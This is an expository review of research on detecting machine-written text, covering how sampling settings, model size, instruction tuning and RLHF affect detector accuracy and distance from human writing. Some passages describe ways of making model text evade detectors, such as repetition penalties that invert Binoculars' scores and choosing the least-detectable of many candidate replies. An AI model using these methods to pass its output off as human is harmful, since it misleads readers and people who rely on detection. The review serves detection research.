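With a repetition penalty of 1.05, the Binoculars detector went from nearly perfect to nearly always wrong. It classifies text as machine-written when the text is predictable, and the penalty made the model's text less predictable than human text. The penalty also raised lexical diversity above the human level. Dubois and colleagues found that the share of distinct words fell below 72% after an average of about 95 words in human texts and 428 in texts with the penalty.

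At an AUROC of 0.07, the penalized texts are still easy to tell from human ones, because reversing the scores gives 0.93, which implies a TV of at least 0.62. At a penalty of 1.10 the AUROC was 0.018, which implies a TV of at least 0.81. Dubois and colleagues note that Binoculars would catch these texts if it also flagged scores above a second threshold. Reversing the scores hardly helps Fast-DetectGPT, whose AUROC was 0.44, because its scores for human and machine texts overlap almost completely.

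Dubois and colleagues did much better with a classifier trained on human texts and a mixture of machine texts from all the settings. It was right at least 95% of the time on every setting, which implies a TV of at least 0.90 for each. Classifiers trained on only one kind of setting often failed on others. For example, those trained on texts with a repetition penalty were right only 57% of the time on top-p texts.

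The mixed classifier's average accuracy fell from 95% to 72% when the researchers replaced the BBC articles in the test set with news articles from another source. The classifier had apparently learned to recognize the particular human texts it was trained on, so the 95% may not apply to human writing in general.

The study also found that the total variation distance between the model's raw and adjusted next-token probabilities had almost no correlation with either detector's AUROC across the settings. A setting can move a model's distribution far from its raw version without making it more or less like human writing.

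### Fooling readers and fooling classifiers

Classifiers and human readers notice different things. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, compared them on text from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The human texts were web pages like those GPT-2 had learned from, so a classifier couldn't succeed merely by recognising a different genre. The researchers trained a separate neural classifier for each setting, with about 250,000 texts of each kind. The readers were university students who had first worked through ten examples. On passages of 192 tokens, the accuracies were:

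| Setting | Classifier | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k 40 | 88% | 64% |
| Top-p 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
| No truncation | 79% | 71% |

Top-k sampling removes the odd words that lead to contradictions and nonsense, which readers notice. But it also makes the model reuse common words more than people do, which a classifier can detect more easily than a reader can. The effect was extreme at the start of a text. When GPT-2 began without a prompt, top-k limited its first token to the same 40 options, and a classifier was right about 90% of the time after two tokens. When the first word came from a human text instead, accuracy at that length fell to about 65%.

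As in the later study of 37 settings, a classifier trained on top-k texts transferred badly to texts sampled without truncation. It was right only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The trade-off that Ippolito and colleagues describe between fooling people and fooling classifiers doesn't hold for every setting. In the quality ratings that Garces Arias and colleagues used, people gave beam search text the lowest score, averaging 2.0 out of 5 compared with 3.26 for human text, and it was also the easiest to detect.

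### Three claims about larger models

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and tested how well detectors worked on versions of different sizes. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), gives these accuracies for a simple classifier:

| Sampling | 124 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 88% | 74% |
| Top-k 40 | 97% | 93% |

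The larger model was harder to detect under both settings. The setting mattered more than the size, since the larger model with top-k was easier to detect than the smaller one without it. RoBERTa, a stronger neural classifier, was right about 95% of the time on the larger model, so the simple classifier's fall to 74% may reflect its own limits as much as any change in the writing.

People often take such results as support for three different claims: that larger models predict human text better, that their samples are closer to human text, and that a given detector catches those samples less often.

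Among base models of similar design and training data, larger ones predict human text better, which developers can measure directly. This brings a model's raw distribution closer to the human one, but its samples may be no closer if the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. Even if a model matched people perfectly, top-p 0.9 would exclude up to 10% of the tokens that people choose, and nearly every long human text would contain at least one excluded token. Post-training can also move a model away from human text.

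Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2023) give the best evidence that larger models' samples are closer to human text, in *From Text to Source*. They had about 50 open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, continue the first ten words of web pages using the same settings. They then trained a classifier for each model and tested it on text from all of them. Classifiers tended to do worse on text from larger models, especially if they were trained on small models. When a classifier had to name the source of each text, it confused human texts mainly with those from a few models of 30 billion parameters or more. However, each classifier learned from only 1,600 texts, and the trend could differ under looser settings than the study's combination of beam search and top-k 10.

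Garces Arias and colleagues found no clear relation between size and detectability, but their open models stop at 11 billion parameters. Their conclusion that size doesn't matter is also stronger than their regression supports. Within model families, AUROC fell by 0.021 for each unit increase in the logarithm of parameter count (p = 0.017). If this is the natural logarithm, a model ten times larger has an AUROC about 0.05 lower, which is as big as the gap between beam search and top-k. The researchers stress that three of the four families showed no significant effect on their own. But the estimate for one of these, Qwen 2, was almost the same as the overall figure, so there may have been too little data to confirm an effect in that family.

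Larger models are not always harder for a given detector to catch. *DACTYL* (2025) tested nine classifiers on 11 models. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, was the third-easiest to detect, and the Gemini 1.5 and Llama families were the hardest. In *MAGE* (2023), a classifier's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.95 on model families missing from its training data. It did worst on OpenAI's models and on FLAN-T5, a Google family whose largest model has 11 billion parameters, although the test also included a model with 130 billion.

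The detector's training data explains some of this. *Which LLMs are Difficult to Detect?* (2024) reports that texts by the Llama and GLM families were hard to detect unless the classifier had trained on those families. For detectors that use a language model's probabilities, the size of that scoring model matters too. According to *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), large scoring models were particularly bad at detecting text generated by small models.

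### Detecting the newest models

Text by the newest models is harder for the average detector to identify, but not necessarily for the best one. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested language models as detectors on texts by three generations of models. Averaged over the detectors, accuracy was 80% on texts by Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, and 73% on texts by Claude Opus 4.7. But that average includes detectors such as Qwen2-72B, which was right 48.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 99.2% across all the generators' texts, which implies an average total variation distance of at least 0.98.

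Detectors have improved along with the models they detect. Desai and colleagues asked successive models whether a person or a machine had written the prose of 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. The choice of detector still matters. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared detectors and found that Pangram scored 0.98 and GPTZero 0.91.

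*Synthetic Sources?* reports perfect scores for Pangram and GPTZero in a test on 200 machine texts and 200 human texts. GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the machine texts by continuing the first four words of human texts. Neither detector flagged any of the 200 human texts, but these came from a public benchmark that the detectors' developers may have trained on.

Mathematical writing is much harder for existing detectors. *SnapJudge* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two frontier models released while the paper was being prepared, to generate proofs and prose based on arXiv papers from 2021. Pangram 4 scored between 0.08 and 0.25 on these passages, where 1 is a perfect score. *SnapJudge* then added 1,150 passages by the two models to its own detectors' training data, about 1.5% of the total. For the detector that reads a paper's source code, the score on GPT-6 Astra's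 proofs rose from 0.40 to 0.79, but the score on Opus 5.5's prose hardly changed, from 0.415 to 0.420. A classifier trained mainly on Opus 5.5's text might do much better, so the low score is only weak evidence that the model writes mathematical prose as people do.

Comparisons between model generations can also mix up the effect of the model with the effect of the prompt. In *Beating the Style Detector* (2026), a classifier's AUROC was 0.999 for o4-mini, 0.952 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.931 for GPT-5.5, but only Claude and GPT-5.5 were imitating particular authors.

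Nakajima and Mizuno's freshly trained classifiers are still the fairest comparison across model generations, but nearly all of them scored too close to 100% to show a trend. Under the earlier assumptions of independent tokens and normally distributed scores, halving the difference per token from 0.02 to 0.01 nats would lower the best possible accuracy on 1,000-token texts only from 99.9% to 98.7%. On 50-token texts it would fall from 76% to 69%, so testing short passages would show much more clearly whether newer models are getting closer to human writing.

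## How instruction tuning and human feedback change detectability

Newer models differ from older ones in post-training as well as size. Instruction tuning and RLHF make certain kinds of answers more likely, which can move a model's text away from the average of human writing.

### Examples in one register

Instruction tuning uses examples of helpful answers, which are mostly explanations in tidy, neutral prose. Suppose such explanations make up 1% of a base model's texts and all of the tuned model's. The total variation distance between the two models is then at least 0.99, even if a person could have written every one of the tuned model's texts. But the distance between the tuned model's answers and people's answers to the same requests could be zero.

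Milička, Marklová and Cvrček show this kind of shift in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (September 2025). They gave 16 models the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of contemporary British English and compared each continuation with what the author wrote next. The comparison used six dimensions of style that Biber derived from his grammatical features. One dimension runs from involved, conversational writing to informational writing. Another runs from references that depend on the situation, such as "here" and "yesterday", to explicit ones.

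People's style also changes in the course of a text. In this corpus, the later passages were on average 1.5 points more informational than the opening ones. Milička and colleagues therefore scaled each model's shift by how much human authors vary between two consecutive passages:

score on a dimension = average difference between human and model continuations / standard error of the differences between the two human passages

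The overall score is the square root of the sum of the six squared scores. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored best, with a shift about as large as the one between the two human passages. Davinci-002, an older base model from OpenAI, also did well, especially on explicit reference, where most other models failed. Most models shifted towards informational writing and explicit references.

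The shift was uneven across genres. Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat version with a version that continues text. The two versions differed much more in fiction than in news or academic writing. We would expect this if tuning pulls every text towards an informational register, because fiction starts furthest from that register. The evidence is indirect, since OpenAI had applied RLHF to both versions.

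The benchmark is an imperfect measure of distance, partly because its score is a model's average error divided by the standard error, which shrinks as the number of texts grows. Suppose the change between a person's two passages has a standard deviation of 6 points, and a model's continuations are off by 3 points on average. With 500 texts, the standard error is 0.27 and the model scores 11. With 2,000 texts, the same model scores 22. The score can rank models on the same texts, but its dependence on corpus size makes it hard to interpret the finding that models did much worse in Czech, where the best score was close to 40. The score also uses only averages, so a model that gave every text the same average style could do well.

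The comparison between base and tuned models isn't quite equal. The base models continued the text, but the tuned ones tended to summarize or evaluate it, so Milička and colleagues instructed the tuned models to continue in the same style for at least five thousand words. Such instructions can change a model's style a great deal. When they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long default instructions from ChatGPT, its style became more like that of newer OpenAI models than like its own style with the short instruction. The advantage of base models was also shown only in English, because no true base model produced usable Czech.

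### What raters prefer

RLHF also brings raters' tastes into a model's writing. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for words that may have entered a model's vocabulary this way. They gave the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and compared the continuations. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of these significantly more often than the human authors did.

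This comparison can't show which stage of post-training added the words, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer them. They had the tuned model write many abstracts from the same keywords and discarded any that contained a well-known marker such as "delve". For each of 30 topics, they chose two abstracts of similar length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. The 400 raters came from English-speaking countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire people for this work. They chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference (p < 0.01).

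The experiment has two limitations. Juzek and Ward excluded almost half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The two abstracts in each pair were also separate pieces of writing, not one text with a few words swapped, so the raters may have been responding to something that tends to accompany these words, such as a more formal tone.

In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) looked for the influence of Nigerian raters on Llama models. Scale AI, a company that supplies raters to AI developers, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi compared the frequencies of two-word sequences in the models' answers with those in Nigerian and American English. The two base models were at about the same point between the two kinds of English, but post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English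 and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. The tuned Llama 2 also avoided contractions, as formal Nigerian writing does.

The explanation is plausible, but Chooi infers that Meta used Scale AI's raters and can't confirm it. The example answers used in instruction tuning may also have changed between the two models. The American corpus may differ in genre as well as nationality, since its most typical sequences include "do you" and "I was", which sound like conversation. The study doesn't support the popular theory that Nigerian raters taught models to say "delve". In samples of similar size, the tuned Llama 3.1 used the word 12 times and the tuned Llama 2 used it 7 times, but as Chooi says, these counts are too small to settle the question.

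### How reward optimization narrows variety

A preference of 52.4% seems too weak to change a model's writing much, but training can amplify it. A reward model usually learns scores whose differences match the odds of one answer beating another. Here the difference is ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. RLHF then typically maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model, where β is a number that the developers choose. The penalty discourages the model from moving too far. The model that achieves the best balance has

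new probability of a text ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Direct preference optimization, the method Meta used for Llama 3, aims at the same distribution without a separate reward model.

Suppose that both people and the instruction-tuned model end 10% of their essays with an upbeat summary, and that raters prefer an essay with this ending 52.4% of the time. The optimum depends strongly on β:

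| β | Essays with an upbeat summary | TV from people is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 10% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 43% | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 93% | 0.83 |

In every row, raters choose the essay without the summary 47.6% of the time, but with a β of 0.02 the model hardly ever leaves the summary out. Real training may stop well before the optimum, so the table illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict any particular model's behaviour.

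Tuning can make a model's writing less varied as well as shift its average. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a study from the research group EleutherAI, finds that instruction tuning and reward-based training differ in how they affect the spread of a model's next-token predictions and the variety of its complete answers.

Post-training is a more likely cause of low variety in AI text than pre-training, because the base models that Cao and colleagues tested wrote text that was more surprising than people's. Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, used GPT-2 to measure how surprising each token was in 200 human essays and 200 by GPT-4 Turbo. The machine essays were less surprising on average, and the surprise varied less within each essay. Basani and Chen attribute this to training that maximizes likelihood, but the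 choice of GPT-2 as the scoring model could also have contributed.

### Detectability after each stage

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, measured detectability after each stage of post-training. They started from Llama-7B, a base model, and compared it with versions that had gone through instruction tuning and then RLHF. One set of models answered questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and the other followed general instructions. The AUROCs of two detectors were:

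| Task | Detector | Base model | After instruction tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Answering questions | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Answering questions | GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Xu and Zubiaga conclude that RLHF makes a model's texts easier to detect, but their results show this only for the instruction task. On Stack Exchange questions, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell at each stage, and GPTZero's ended about where it started. Each test used 100 human and 100 machine texts, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.84, about two standard errors, is weak evidence of a real decline. The rise from 0.68 to 0.91 is far too large to be due to chance.

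Length explains some of that rise. On average, outputs were three times longer after instruction tuning and longer still after RLHF, and both detectors generally did better on longer texts. When asked what soil suits a cactus, for example, the base model answered in six words, while the model with RLHF wrote a paragraph that also covered watering and sunlight. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also reports that tuned models gave longer explanations than their base versions for every model and benchmark tested.

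Length also complicates the finding that tuned models repeat themselves more. The proportion of distinct word sequences fell from 0.42 in the base model's outputs to 0.24 after instruction tuning and 0.18 after RLHF, but longer texts naturally repeat more sequences. A measure of how similar the outputs were in meaning rose from 0.06 to 0.09 and then fell to 0.07, so it doesn't show variety falling at every stage.

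The human texts for the instruction task were also a poor match, because they were experts' answers to biomedical questions, while the models responded to everyday requests such as explaining how to play badminton. The AUROCs therefore partly reflect a difference in subject. This matters less for the trend, because the human texts stayed the same while the model changed.

The two tasks also differed in where the training data came from. For Stack Exchange, people wrote the example answers, other users voted on them, and the human comparison texts came from the same websites. For the instruction task, an OpenAI model wrote the examples, and language models imitated human raters. Perhaps post-training makes a model's text more like human writing when it uses people's writing and judgements, and less like it when it uses those of other models. But the tasks differed in other ways, including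 how much code the answers contained, so this study can't test the idea.

### A study that found no difference

In May 2026, Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argued that post-training doesn't cause the style people associate with AI. The study covers 17 models and 24 features, including punctuation marks, headers, lists and phrases such as "in conclusion". For each feature, Mahapatra divided its rate in a model's essays by its rate in a large sample of human text, so a ratio of 1 means that the model uses the feature as often as people do. The study contains four pairs of base and tuned models, with these average ratios:

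| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral, 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

The average ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, but the test couldn't distinguish even these very large changes from noise. The high p-values are therefore weak evidence for Mahapatra's conclusion that post-training doesn't change style.

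The averages are noisy because a single feature can dominate them. The tuned OLMo model used headers at about 2,100 times the human rate, and that feature alone accounts for more than 80% of its average. When one value is far larger than all the others, the average and its standard error are about equal, so a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.3 no matter how extreme that value is. If Mahapatra's p-values come from such a test across the features, they were very unlikely to be small.

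The one pair with the opposite result, Llama 3.1, has a similar problem. More than half of the base model's average comes from "delve into", which it used at 178 times the human rate. The phrase is so rare in the human sample that this ratio is unstable. Without each version's most extreme feature, the average would be about 5 for the base model and 7 for the tuned one.

The Mistral pair also isn't a true match, since the base model is version 0.3 and the tuned model is version 0.2. All the prompts asked for essays on subjects such as remote work and climate change, but the human text was a broad mixture of documents. Essays written by people would also contain "in conclusion" more often than that mixture does. Mahapatra calls this effect "context shift" and believes it explains much of the AI style. That may be right, but measuring it would require human essays on the same subjects.

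The average ratio is also a poor measure of distance from human writing. In a separate experiment, Mahapatra trained a small model with a strong incentive to spread its predictions over more tokens. Its average ratio was 0.78, much closer to 1 than any commercial model's, but it never used an ellipsis or parentheses. It was also much worse at predicting human text than the same model trained without the incentive, with a perplexity of 787 compared with 48, so its raw distribution must have been further from people's.

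Other studies, including Reinhart and colleagues' comparison of grammar, find consistent differences between matched pairs. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found that in all eight pairs of models it compared, the tuned model's replies shared more sentence structures with the text they responded to, and were closer to it in meaning, than the untuned model's. If tuning had no effect, the chance of all eight pairs differing in the same direction would be 1 in 128. With four pairs it would be 1 in 8, too high for even a perfectly consistent pattern to be convincing.

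Results for the eight pairs also depended on the measure. Tuning made replies more similar in wording in some pairs but not in others. The tuned models' replies also shared more structures with unrelated texts, which suggests that they contain more of certain common structures. After the researchers adjusted for this, the base models were more likely than the tuned ones to reuse a structure from the text they were answering.

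Mahapatra's study therefore mostly doesn't conflict with the others, because its data are compatible with a large effect of post-training. Its more useful finding is that base models can already have some of the style. Developers may have trained recent base models on web pages that chatbots wrote. Milička and colleagues say they can't rule this out for Llama and Mistral, so they treat davinci-002 as a cleaner example of a model before post-training.

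### Base models that pass as human

*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram rated Llama-3-8B's continuations of human openings 98.8% likely to be human when the base model wrote them and 17.1% likely when the tuned model did. These scores alone do not establish that the base model writes almost exactly as people do, or that post-training creates nearly all of the distance from human writing.

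These numbers support only half of that conclusion. A detector's score lies between 0 and 1, so the difference between its average scores on two collections can't exceed the TV between them. If Pangram scores real human texts close to 100%, as its low false-positive rate suggests, the TV between the tuned model and people is at least about 0.8. The same calculation for the base model gives a lower bound of about 0.01, which is compatible with almost any distance.

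The result could mean that the base model's texts are close to human ones, or that Pangram has learned to recognize chatbot habits that base models lack. Pangram has little reason to train its detector on base models, because its customers want to catch chatbot text and few people write with base models. Pangram has had a similar gap before, with Muse-Glimmer's abstracts.

Reinhart and colleagues' results with grammatical features imply a total variation distance of at least 0.5 between the Llama 3 base models' text and human writing. This is some evidence that Pangram misses base-model text that another classifier could detect. Both explanations could be partly right, because a base model's text could be much closer to human writing than its tuned version's and still be easy to detect with the right classifier.

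### How to separate the explanations

A better experiment would train a new classifier on each stage of the same model. OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, would be a good choice because its base and tuned versions are both public. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Give every version the same few thousand human openings and generate the continuations with the same sampling settings, including raw sampling, since truncation alone can make a base model detectable.
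2. Cut the continuations and the authors' own text to the same lengths, such as 50 and 200 tokens.
3. For each version, train a new classifier on the same number of texts and the same human examples.
4. Run Pangram on the same test texts.

If Pangram classifies the base model's texts as human and the new classifier is also close to chance, the base model's writing is probably close to human writing. If the new classifier is right 90% of the time, Pangram is missing a detectable difference. If the new classifier is close to chance, researchers could double the number of training texts several times to see whether its accuracy rises. They should also include passages where the tuned model continues the text without any chat instructions, to separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the prompt.

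Finding out which part of post-training is responsible would take a different experiment, one that starts from a single base model and changes one thing at a time, such as whether people or another model wrote the example answers. Chooi suggests keeping the base model and the examples fixed while changing the community the raters come from. Training with several values of β would also show how much of the distance comes from the raters' preferences and how much from optimizing too hard for them.

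## Whether the remaining difference is style or behaviour

Post-training can change both the wording of a model's answers and the advice they contain, and a detector's success rate doesn't distinguish between these changes. Suppose 80% of people answer a message about chest pain with "see a doctor" and the rest with "it'll pass", while a model answers "consult a healthcare professional" 80% of the time and "this should resolve on its own" otherwise. A classifier could identify the source every time, although people and the model give the same advice in the same proportions. The total variation distance is 1 between their texts and 0 between their advice.

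One view is that most of the detectable difference is stylistic. Detectors pick up punctuation, a formal register and favourite words such as "tapestry", and an editor could change all of these without changing what the text recommends. These differences harm nobody, and we don't worry about similar ones between British and American doctors.

The opposing view is that a detectable model is by definition not doing what people do, and nobody has shown that it differs only in wording. Training that rewards the words raters like also rewards the opinions and advice they like. A model's text can also be an action, such as refusing a request or issuing a command to a computer, so some of the difference may lie in choices and judgements.

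If the same rule turns each text into a decision, such as "advises seeing a doctor" or "doesn't", the total variation (TV) distance between human and AI decisions can't exceed the TV distance between their texts. Any difference in how often humans and models make a decision is also a difference in how often they write the texts that express it. For plainly prompted models, the TV distance between texts is close to 1, its maximum. This limit therefore rules out almost nothing, so researchers have to remove the style and measure again.

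### Removing one layer at a time

In a layer-removal test, researchers apply the same change to every text in the human and AI collections, train a new classifier on the changed texts, and measure its accuracy on held-out ones. They can start by removing the formatting, then have a model paraphrase the texts to replace the wording, and then translate them into another language. The same change can't create a difference between the two collections, so whatever the new classifier detects was already in the originals.

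If the new classifier fails, either the removed layer contained the whole difference or the classifier missed what was left. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) makes this distinction for the Turing test, using more than 3,800 human interrogators. People found GPT-5's responses harder to recognize than GPT-4's, but as an interrogator, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at telling machine responses from human ones. People's failure to recognize machine responses therefore didn't by itself show that the difference had gone.

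Sun, Yin and colleagues (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025) ran layer-removal tests on five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each chatbot to the same prompts, kept 1,000 of these for testing, and trained a classifier to name the model that wrote each answer. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, rewrote the answers.

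| What the classifier received | Accuracy | Average TV between two models is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% | 0.96 |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 0.94 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 0.86 |
| Formatting only, with a placeholder for the text | 73.1% | 0.66 |
| Paraphrases | 91.4% | 0.89 |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% | 0.90 |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% | 0.48 |

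The last column comes from the accuracy, a. A classifier with that accuracy gives a text any particular wrong name with an average probability of (1 − a)/4. On average, then, it would label a share a of Claude's texts "Claude", for example, and (1 − a)/4 of another model's. TV is at least the difference between these shares, so averaged over all pairs of models it is at least a − (1 − a)/4.

Removing punctuation and formatting lowered the accuracy by only two points, yet a classifier given only the formatting named the right model 73% of the time. The layers contain much of the same evidence, so a classifier that loses one can rely on another. Subtracting these accuracies therefore doesn't show how much of the difference is formatting.

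Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that meaning matters more than exact word choice, but the results don't quite establish this, because a list of shuffled words was nearly as informative. Translation also preserves much that most people would call style, including the order of the points, the number of examples and the amount of hedging. When the researchers used a language model to describe the differences, it described ChatGPT's answers as detailed explanations and Claude's as short and direct. Both habits would remain after translation into Chinese.

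Summaries remove more of this, but they are also shorter, which by itself makes them harder to classify, so the 58% could understate how much the models' content differs. It still shows that the models choose different content, although the difference may only be that one mentions more side issues than another.

The study compares models only with each other, but its results imply a minimum distance from people. TV obeys the triangle inequality, so if two models are 0.90 apart after translation, their distances from people's answers to the same prompts, translated in the same way, add up to at least 0.90. The five models' average TV from people is therefore at least 0.45 after translation and 0.24 after summarizing. Habits that all five models share add nothing to this bound, so the real distance could be much larger. A single model could also be closer to people than the average.

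### Tone in social media replies

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compares text written by language models with text written by people. Social scientists have begun to use these models as substitutes for human participants, and often check their realism by asking people whether the text sounds human. Pagan and colleagues instead used a neural classifier, and also measured which features differed. They had nine open models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit while imitating particular users.

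When a model received only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform. Giving the model ten of the user's replies made its text harder to detect than the description had, and so did giving it related posts by the same user. With the best set-up for each model, the classifier's accuracy mostly fell to between 75% and 85%. Base models were usually the hardest to detect, which fits the evidence on post-training.

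The researchers then had each model write 20 candidate replies and kept the one that a second classifier rated most likely to be human. That typically lowered the accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, but never to chance. An accuracy of 70% to 80% implies a TV of at least 0.4 to 0.6, which is a lot for single sentences. Some of that distance may come from subject matter, because the human messages were a random sample and not replies to the same posts.

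Imitation removed some differences much more easily than others. On X, hashtags and emojis were at first among the best clues that a post was AI-written, but they became less important once the models had examples to copy. Measures of toxicity became more important on X and Reddit. The researchers also counted words in 194 categories. Far fewer categories differed after the improvements, but "positive emotion" still did on Bluesky and X, as did "negative emotion" on Reddit.

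The importance scores show that toxicity helped the classifier tell the models' replies from human ones. This is some evidence of a difference in behaviour, because hostility or warmth in a reply is partly a matter of wording but also part of how someone treats another person. The scores don't show whether the models' replies were too polite or too rude.

Pagan and colleagues also report a trade-off between making replies hard to detect and matching the meaning of the user's actual reply. On Bluesky, the median similarity to the actual reply was 0.36 when the model was given only a description of the user, 0.32 for the replies chosen as hardest to detect, and 0.51 for those chosen as closest to the actual reply.

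The comparison needs a human baseline because two people who reply to the same post rarely make the same point. A model's score of 0.32 would be poor if two people's replies typically fell only 0.3 short of perfect agreement, but it would match another person's if their replies, too, scored about 0.3. The 0.51 also doesn't show what models can do on their own, because picking that candidate requires knowing the answer in advance.

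### Similar answers from different models

Creativity tests come closer to measuring choices, because the answers can be too short to have much style. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three of them to 102 people and to seven models from different developers. One test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork, another for a chain of 20 words in which each follows from the last, and a third for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. They embedded each set of answers and measured the average distance between two people and between two models:

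| Test | Between two people | Between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Uses for an object, single-word answers only | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Chain of words | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, but different models tended to give the same original answers. Asking for imaginative answers and promising $200 for the highest score raised the distance in the first test to 0.58, still well short of 0.74. The list of ten words is the cleanest comparison because everyone gave the same number of words and wrote no sentences. A detector that recognized models from such lists would be relying on their choice of words, not their phrasing.

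*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares AI models' legal judgements with people's, attributes the similarity between models to their similar designs, their shared objective of predicting the next token, and their overlapping post-training methods.

The evidence from longer answers is less secure. Jiang and co-authors (2025) called language models an "Artificial Hivemind" because different models gave similar answers to open questions. They counted two answers as convergent if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.8, and 61% of pairs of answers to the same prompt passed that threshold. The baseline was answers to different prompts, which had a typical similarity of about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the claim.

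That comparison sets the baseline too low, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted answers to the same question by their main idea and compared those with different ideas. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the answers were sorted. The original paper's pairs passed that 0.8 threshold two to three times as often, so the effect is real but much smaller.

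They also asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, some of which offered several metaphors, 80.5% compared time to a river. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so this agreement may not set the models apart from people. If 80% of people would choose it too, the models match people on this question. If only 30% would, the total variation distance between people's choices and the models' is at least 0.5. Neither the original paper nor the re-examination has the human answers needed to tell.

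The similarity across models is compatible with Sun and colleagues' high accuracy. Five models can all compare time to a river and still be easy to identify from how each one describes it.

### Change over the years

People's writing changes as they age and their lives change, while a model's parameters stay fixed after training. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,086 scientific abstracts, Reddit posts and news articles that 412 people wrote between 2012 and 2024. For each document, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a DeepSeek model wrote one with the same topic keywords and length. The paper measures drift by averaging each author's texts by year and adding up the distances between consecutive yearly averages.

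People's writing drifted more in meaning, as measured by embeddings, than their matched model's in 75% to 85% of cases. It also drifted more on 20 measures of sentiment, readability and apparent personality in 76% to 97% of cases. Giving the models summaries of their earlier texts didn't remove this difference. But the models' vocabulary changed more from year to year in at least two-thirds of cases. A classifier that used only how irregularly the 20 measures changed distinguished human authors from models with 94% accuracy, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.88 between human and model writing over whole careers.

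"Drift" may be a misleading name for much of this difference. The dataset contains one abstract per year from each of 100 scientists over five years, so a scientist's drift is the distance between one abstract and the next. That distance would be large for anyone whose abstracts vary, even if their writing didn't change over time, and human texts vary more than machine texts. Shuffling each scientist's abstracts across the years would test this, because the measured drift would shrink only if it reflected real change over time.

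The news articles are better evidence because there are about 31 per journalist on average. Even there, a lack of change mainly reflects the difference between a fixed program and a living person. It matters to researchers who want to simulate someone's life, but it isn't obviously dangerous.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

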